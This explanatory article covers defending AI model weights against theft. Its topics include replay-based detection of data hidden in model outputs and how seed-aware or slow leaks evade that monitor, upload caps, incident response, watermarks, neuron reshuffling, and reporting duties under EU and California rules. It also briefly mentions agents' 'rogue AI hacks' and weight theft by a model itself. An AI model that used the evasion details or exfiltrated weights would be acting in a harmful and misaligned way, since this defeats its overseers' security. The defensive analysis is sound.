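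The calculation works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets on A = 1, at odds that are fair if the event happens at rate q. If the server is honest, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the total ever reaching $200 is at most one in 200. The defender can therefore check the total after every response for as long as the server runs and raise an alarm if it reaches $200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.5%, or 1% after allowing for errors in estimating q, whereas a cumulative-sum test will always raise one eventually.

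The example keeps λ at 25, the maximum the rule allows when q is 0.02. The real rule sets λ before each response, using only earlier responses, and λ is zero if the mismatch rate so far is no higher than q. With the same six responses, it would give about 1,661 instead of 2,073, and the average would still be at least 237.

The experiment also could not have supported a q as low as 0.02, which would require at least 359 harmless responses with no such mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated q from 125 responses, so it could not be below about 0.056. At that value, three events in six responses would not trigger an alarm.

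### Where the sequential test could struggle

Every attack stream in the experiment contained hidden data from the first response. A real theft may start after months of honest operation, which would delay detection because the rule for λ averages over the whole history. If q is 0.02, A = 1 in 1% of the first 1,000 responses, all honest, and a thief then causes A = 1 in every second response, about 20 more responses would pass before λ rose above zero and the evidence could start to grow. After 100,000 honest responses, the delay would be about 2,100 responses. Restarting the test regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds a small chance of a false alarm.

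A thief could also tamper with only a few responses. In the same example, if one response in 100 contained hidden data, the overall rate of A = 1 would be about 1.5%. That is below q, so the test would probably never raise an alarm. Running a separate test for each customer account should help, because the thief has to collect the tampered responses through some accounts, and most of the responses to those accounts may be tampered with. Running a separate test for each server would help if the thief controlled only some of the servers.

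The guarantee against false alarms holds only while conditions match those under which the defender estimated q. If customers start asking for code instead of conversation, or engineers update the server's software, the defender may have to estimate q again. As with a traffic baseline, the server must not have been compromised when the estimate was made. Each company will need its own estimate, because the servers in the experiment handled one request at a time. A busy server handles many at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and could cause more harmless mismatches.

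### Attackers who know the seed

An intruder who knows the seed can work out which token the trusted machine will check for and make the tampering look much more like rounding. The table shows how often the sequential test caught this attack within 250 responses, for each model at three rates of leakage in bits per token.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 45.9% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
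| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The test did badly on the two models at the bottom because their harmless responses contained many mismatches. About 1.7% of their tokens didn't match, compared with about 0.5% for the other two, and more of those mismatches came at wide margins. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A small rounding difference may change which weights the model uses and so have a much larger effect on the scores. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to test it. Many of the largest models have the same design, so if the hypothesis is right, the test may do badly on them too.

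These weaker results come from an attack in which the intruder knows the seed, which the researchers call a stress test. Most companies should plan for them, because an ordinary inference server does its own sampling, and an intruder who controls it can probably read the seed. Keeping the seed secret requires a different design, such as a separate, isolated machine that picks the tokens.

Companies can make both attacks harder by not sending customers the probabilities of the tokens in a response, because the accomplice in the experiment needed them to recover the hidden data. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, Anthropic's interface has no field for these probabilities, OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3. Withholding them defeats the attacks as tested, though an intruder could find a slower method that doesn't need them.

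### How much leaves before the alarm

When the sequential test does catch a theft, the thief has taken very little. In the middle test on Qwen3-32B, half of the alarms came by the 85th response. The responses averaged about 450 tokens and leaked 0.026 bits per token, so about 1,000 bits (120 bytes) had leaked by then. In the simpler attack, the figure was less than 100 bytes for every model.

Those figures assume that the company checks every response. If it checks one in 3,000, the thief sends about 3,000 times as much data before the alarm goes off, or roughly 370 kilobytes on Qwen3-32B. That is a negligible part of a model and a small part of most adapters, but it is enough to hold more than 10,000 cryptographic keys.

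A thief who leaks data too slowly for the test to detect can continue indefinitely. The next table assumes a leak of 0.02 bits per token and a cap of 0.1 terabytes a day.

| What leaves | Tokens needed | Time if the thief can use every response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 44 years |
| The same model compressed to 62.5 GB | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2.7 years |
| A 200 MB adapter | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 days |
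| A 256-bit key | 12,800 | Less than a second |

Replay and the cap together make stealing the weights so slow that the model is out of date before the theft finishes. Redwood Research hoped the cap alone would achieve this. The adapter is much less safe. Stealing it would take 320 days if the thief could collect only 1% of the responses, but a company can't be sure the thief is limited to 1%.

### Making the replay exact

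The remaining leak depends on the allowance for rounding, which a company wouldn't need if it could reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that this is possible without slowing the server. He ran standard, unmodified software on several kinds of Nvidia chip and got results identical to the last bit whenever five conditions were the same: the model of chip, the software, the number format, the way the work was divided between chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together).

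Only the batch size normally changes while the server is running, so the server has to record only one extra number per step. The trusted machine can then recreate the conditions, and any difference means that the server didn't do what it reported. The main exception was some software for compressed models, because its order of additions depended on tiny variations in the chip's timing. Other software ran compressed models without this problem.

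Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the exact results of several Nvidia chips, so the trusted machine may not need the same hardware. He checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights, which is far smaller than the models most worth stealing. A large service would also have to keep accurate records for many types of chip and frequent software updates. A compromised server might report a false batch size, so the company would need to confirm the size from another source, such as the times at which the gateway passed on requests.

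Exact replay still wouldn't protect a key if the company checked only a sample. At 0.02 bits per token, a key fits in about 26 responses of 500 tokens. If the company checks one response in 3,000, it has less than a 1% chance of checking any of the 26. To stop the key from leaving, it would have to replay every response before sending it. Since replay is three to five times as fast as writing the response, this would add roughly 20% to 33% to the cost of running the model. Customers would also see none of the answer until the check finished.

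## Responding to an alert and testing the defences

When one of these checks raises an alarm, someone has to decide quickly whether to interrupt a transfer that is probably harmless. A company therefore needs to plan the order of its response in advance, including which steps software may take without human approval.

### The response in order

| Step | Can software do it alone? | Cost of a false alarm |
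|---|---|---|
| 1. Throttle or cut the flow | Yes, for a single destination or account | A late backup or one annoyed customer |
| 2. Isolate the machine | Yes, if other servers can take over its work | Some lost capacity until staff reconnect it |
| 3. Preserve logs and memory | Yes | Storage space |
| 4. Work out the most that can have left | Partly, by adding up meter readings | An hour of an analyst's time |
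| 5. Identify the artifact | Partly, by searching file-access logs | A few hours of an analyst's time |
| 6. Revoke keys | Only those that programs can renew automatically | Broken jobs and an engineer's afternoon |
| 7. Look for other routes | Software can search, but a person has to judge the results | A day or more for several analysts |
| 8. Notify regulators, partners and customers | No | Needless worry and a public correction |

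The costs in the table are rough, but a company can put its own figures on them. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss a step prevents when the alarm is real, and C the cost of the step when the alarm is false. Software should take the step alone if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If one alarm in 100 is real, the company pays for 99 false alarms to stop one theft. Interrupting a backup might cost $200 each time, so the false alarms would cost $19,800 per theft stopped, which is a small price for protecting a model's weights. If each alarm cuts off every customer at a cost of $1 million, the false alarms would cost $99 million. Software can therefore cut a single flow automatically, but a person should decide whether to shut the customer gateway. That person has to be reachable at night and on weekends, since thieves mostly work outside business hours.

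Throttling a transfer gives investigators longer to watch it, and the thief may mistake the slowdown for ordinary congestion, but data keeps leaving. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take three months to send and a 200-megabyte adapter only 27 minutes. Throttling is reasonable when the only plausible target is a full set of weights, but cutting the connection is safer when the target could be something smaller.

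Isolating a machine means blocking all its connections except one for the responders. They should leave it switched on, because its memory may hold the malware and the key used to encrypt the stolen files, and turning it off would erase both. Like a crash report, a memory copy from an inference server may contain the model's weights, so it should stay inside the zone and be added to the inventory.

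Saving logs takes so few resources that software can do it at every alarm. The copies should go to a store where the suspect machine can't delete anything, and routine deletion should stop. If firewall logs are kept for only seven days and staff spend a week debating whether the alarm is real, the record of how the theft began will be gone.

File-access logs show what the suspect account read before the transfer, and a content-inspection tool may have matched the transferred data to the fingerprint of a known file. If neither identifies what was taken, responders have to assume that the intruder took the most valuable artifact small enough to have been sent in that transfer.

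Responders should also revoke every credential the intruder could have read, even without proof that it left the network. If one of these is a key that decrypts stored weights, the company also has to re-encrypt its remaining copies with a new key, though this won't protect a copy the thief already holds. Revocation may alert an intruder who has a second way out, which is a reason to look for other routes first. But if any of the credentials can read the weights, waiting is too dangerous.

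The ShinyHunters affiliates moved data out in six ways, so blocking the route that triggered the alert may only shift the theft to another route. Responders should search the whole network for the destination, program and account involved in the alert.

### How much a three-day theft can take

Suppose a company protects a 1-terabyte model with an upload cap of 100 gigabytes a day. An intruder begins sending data on day 1, an alarm goes off on day 2, and staff stop the transfer on day 3. The intruder can have taken at most 300 gigabytes.

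The company can lower this bound with its own records. Suppose the meters counted 100 gigabytes on each of the first two days and 60 on the third, or 260 in total. If normal responses account for 182 gigabytes, based on the customer gateway's token counts, 78 gigabytes remain unexplained.

| What may have left | Size | Within the 300 GB bound? | Within the unexplained 78 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights as stored | 1 TB | No | No |
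| The weights, compressed about 7-fold | 144 GB | Yes | No |
| The weights, compressed 16-fold | 62.5 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Adapters of 200 MB | 200 MB each | Yes, up to 1,500 | Yes, up to 390 |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Yes | Yes |

The bound rules out theft of the weights file in its stored form, but a thief who compressed the weights could have taken the whole model. The company also can't rule out the loss of any adapter or key. Any data hidden inside the 182 gigabytes of responses would be in addition to the bound. If the thief could use 1% of that volume, they could have taken another 1.8 gigabytes, which is little compared with the weights but enough for nine adapters.

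Records of the hacked machine's processor use from the days before the alarm are worth saving because they may show whether the thief compressed anything. Brown and colleagues point out that extreme compression takes computation on the victim's servers, which a defender might notice. A thief who spread the work out would leave a fainter trace.

Cutting the connection automatically when the alarm went off would have lowered the bound only to 200 gigabytes, because a thief can send a the whole day's allowance in one burst. Limiting the transfer speed helps more, because 62.5 gigabytes takes about seven hours to send at 20 megabits per second, and cutting the connection within that time would have prevented the theft of the complete model.

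The date the theft began affects the bound even more than how quickly responders cut the connection. If the intruder had been sending data for 14 days, the median stay in Mandiant's investigations, the bound would be 1.4 terabytes, which is larger than the entire model. The calculation also assumes that the intruder couldn't change the device enforcing the cap and had no other route for sending data out. Responders should recalculate the bound if they find an earlier sign of the intruder or a second route.

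### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that tells the owner which copy a thief took. Brown and colleagues hid 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record a time and a data centre or server. They did it by nudging randomly chosen weights by a very small amount:

nudge = 6σ ÷ √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. Take a single bit spread over 10,000 weights. Each nudge is 6% of σ, too small to stand out. An owner who knows the pattern of upward and downward nudges can add up all 10,000 weights in that pattern. The nudges then total 600σ, while the natural variation between weights contributes only about 100σ.

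Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. The researchers then trained the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message.

The paper calls the method "both effective and cheap", but the experiment is better evidence that it is cheap than that it is effective. The researchers marked one layer and assumed that others would behave the same way. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Their method for restoring a heavily compressed model used up to a billion tokens of further training, about 800 times as much as they used to test the watermark. A thief who compressed the weights to get them past an upload cap would probably retrain the model in a similar way, so whether the mark would survive is an important open question.

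The owner also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark. If the thief publishes or sells them, the mark can show which server to investigate and help the owner in court, but it doesn't help if the thief runs the model in private. Marking each copy differently makes other defences slightly harder to run, because every copy needs its own hash in the content tools, and the machine that replays responses must load the same marked copy as the server, or the scores won't quite match.

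### Changing the weights so that stolen pieces don't fit

A company can also make a slow theft less useful by regularly rearranging the weights. Each layer of a neural network consists of many small units, called neurons. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all the weights attached to them, doesn't change the model's answers. But if the company makes a swap between Monday and Tuesday, a thief who copies the first half of a layer on Monday and the second half on Tuesday may end up with one neuron twice and be missing the other.

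If the company randomly reshuffles a model's neurons halfway through a theft, the thief gets 75% of them on average, a third of those twice. If the theft takes 62 days and the company reshuffles daily, the thief gets about 63% and has no record of how the pieces from different days line up. Reshuffling is very fast, according to Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research. To get around it, a thief has to either put the neurons back into a standard order after every reshuffle, which may be hard to do unnoticed, or send out much more data.

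Brown and colleagues tested a related change, which rotates the weights in a model's attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones). They undid it for a single layer in only tens of training steps. They had difficulty undoing it for a whole model, but they made only one attempt and had other things to study, so this is weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

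The defence does nothing against a theft that finishes between two changes. In the three-day example, a thief with the full allowance could send the compressed model in 15 hours, so a daily change might come too late. The defence also doesn't help if the thief first saves a complete copy inside the network and then sends it out slowly, but the company can set an alarm for such a large new file. Each change also gives the weights a new hash, so the company has to update the content tools every time.

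### What a company must report, and when

The EU's rules cover theft of model weights more broadly than California's. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists theft of weights, including by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and covers theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

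| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Yes | Generally no |
| First report | Within 5 days of becoming aware that its model was involved | Within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| More urgent cases | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
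| Later reports | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final one within 60 days | An amended report, if the developer chooses |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in a 24-hour case |

SB 53 also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. A theft could eventually lead to such harm, but the duty would begin when the harm occurred. The codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the same deadlines as the original. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed two more AI bills in August 2026. Developers should therefore check the latest text before relying on these deadlines.

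If staff in the three-day example conclude on day 3 that a theft of the weights is reasonably likely, a company that has signed the EU code must report it by day 8, because the code covers reasonable suspicion as well as proof. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. A company that doesn't yet know something can say so in the report, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation first. SB 53 would not require a report if nobody had been hurt.

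The Hugging Face break-in tested these rules, although the agents took no weights. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold. LawAI, a research institute, had found it "far from clear" whether the California, New York and Illinois laws covered it. The EU's AI Office received a disclosure, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the EU's reporting duty also has important limitations, and that regulators need to interpret it in light of its purpose if they want to hear about similar incidents.

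OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). From January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, but the same condition of death or injury applies to stolen weights, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also set a 72-hour deadline. Three of its four triggers don't require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

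The EU code also requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. LaRoche points out that the state laws don't specify what evidence a developer must keep. A developer that follows only the state laws could therefore file its report on time and then let the supporting logs expire.

### Testing with harmless dummy files

A company can find out whether its response works by staging a theft of something worthless. It fills a file with random numbers, gives it the same kind of header as a real model and adds its hash and fingerprints to the content tools. A tester then sends the file from the weights zone to an outside server that the company owns, using each route on the list of outbound flows, at several sizes and speeds. The results might look like this:

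| Dummy transfer | Caught | Typical time to alarm | Typical amount out before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GB at 100 megabits per second | 10 of 10 | 4 minutes | 7.5 GB |
| 200 MB at 100 megabits per second | 9 of 10 | 3 minutes | 200 MB |
| 200 MB at 20 MB a day | 1 of 10 | 8 days | 200 MB |

The tools detected 20 of the 30 transfers, but some of those detections came too late to prevent the theft. They stopped the large file after an eighth of it had left. They also detected nine of the ten fast adapter-sized transfers, but each took only 16 seconds, so the whole file had left before the alarm. The slow transfers mostly went undetected, as the cumulative-sum test would predict.

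Ten tests are also too few to establish a high catch rate. If the tools catch all n of n independent transfers, the true catch rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as low as

0.05^(1/n).

That is 74% for ten tests, 90% for 30 and 99% for 300. Small, fast transfers are easy to automate, so a company can run hundreds of them. For very slow transfers, it can add simulated uploads to months of recorded traffic and see when the statistical test would have raised an alarm. This doesn't check whether the sensors that record the traffic would pick up a real upload.

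Because the dummy file's size is known, it can also be used to test the logs. The tester should first delete the logs on the sending machine, as an intruder might, to see whether central copies survive. An investigator who hasn't seen the test plan should then try to work out from the remaining logs what left, when and by which route. The amount of data they find should match the file's size, apart from a few percent for addressing information. The investigator should repeat the search about four months later, because an espionage group can easily go unnoticed for that long. The company should record whether each log was complete, partial or gone.

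Only a few people should know about a test, because staff will respond differently if they know about it. Those few should keep a sealed record of each dummy file's size, destination and schedule, and reveal it only after the responders have cut the flow. OpenAI's on-call staff let an early alarm pass once responders had traced it to an evaluation, so responders should check any claim that an alert is only a test against the record, byte for byte.

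The upload cap needs a separate test, in which a tester tries to send 110 gigabytes through a 100-gigabyte limit at a quiet time and checks that the last 10 gigabytes are held back. To test replay verification, the company can replace a known number of tokens at random in responses to its own test account and count how many of the altered responses the check flags.

Large developers already hire people to simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic described using these exercises to find weaknesses it had overlooked, and using outside testers to confirm that its safeguards work. Outside audits of its first design led to important changes. Its 2025 report doesn't give detection rates or response times, so outsiders can't tell how reliably or quickly the company would stop a theft.

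Passing the test shows that the sensors, rules and staff worked together to catch one kind of file, sent by one route at one speed on one day. This is weak evidence that they would catch a thief who encrypts the data, controls the monitoring software or uses an untested route. A failed test is more informative, because if a plain file with a known hash can leave unnoticed, a disguised one can too.

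### Signs of decay

Defences weaken between tests, mostly because people make reasonable decisions that nobody reverses. For example, an analyst mutes an alarm during a noisy software upgrade and forgets to turn it back on. Or someone adds a rule that lets the dummy files through so that tests don't bother people, and the rule stays in place and hides the next failure. Anthropic planned to track how promptly its staff resolve exceptions to its controls, and any company can similarly count the exceptions that are past their end date or never had one.

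Muted alarms are harder to notice because a lack of alerts can also mean a lack of attacks. The company can check for them by comparing the number of alerts with the number of false alarms it expects. If 1,000 servers each raise a false alarm about every 740 days, the company should see nine or ten a week. A week with none would happen by chance only about once in 13,000 weeks, so a broken sensor or a muted rule is much more likely. Alarms that analysts close within seconds, without a note, are a similar warning sign.

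An outdated baseline can cause problems whether traffic has grown or fallen. If traffic has grown, false alarms become more frequent, and staff may raise the threshold when they should be finding out where the growth came from. If traffic has fallen, perhaps because customers moved to a newer model, a thief can send out data without pushing the total above the old average. An upload cap that the company raised for a busy launch and never lowered also leaves room for theft.
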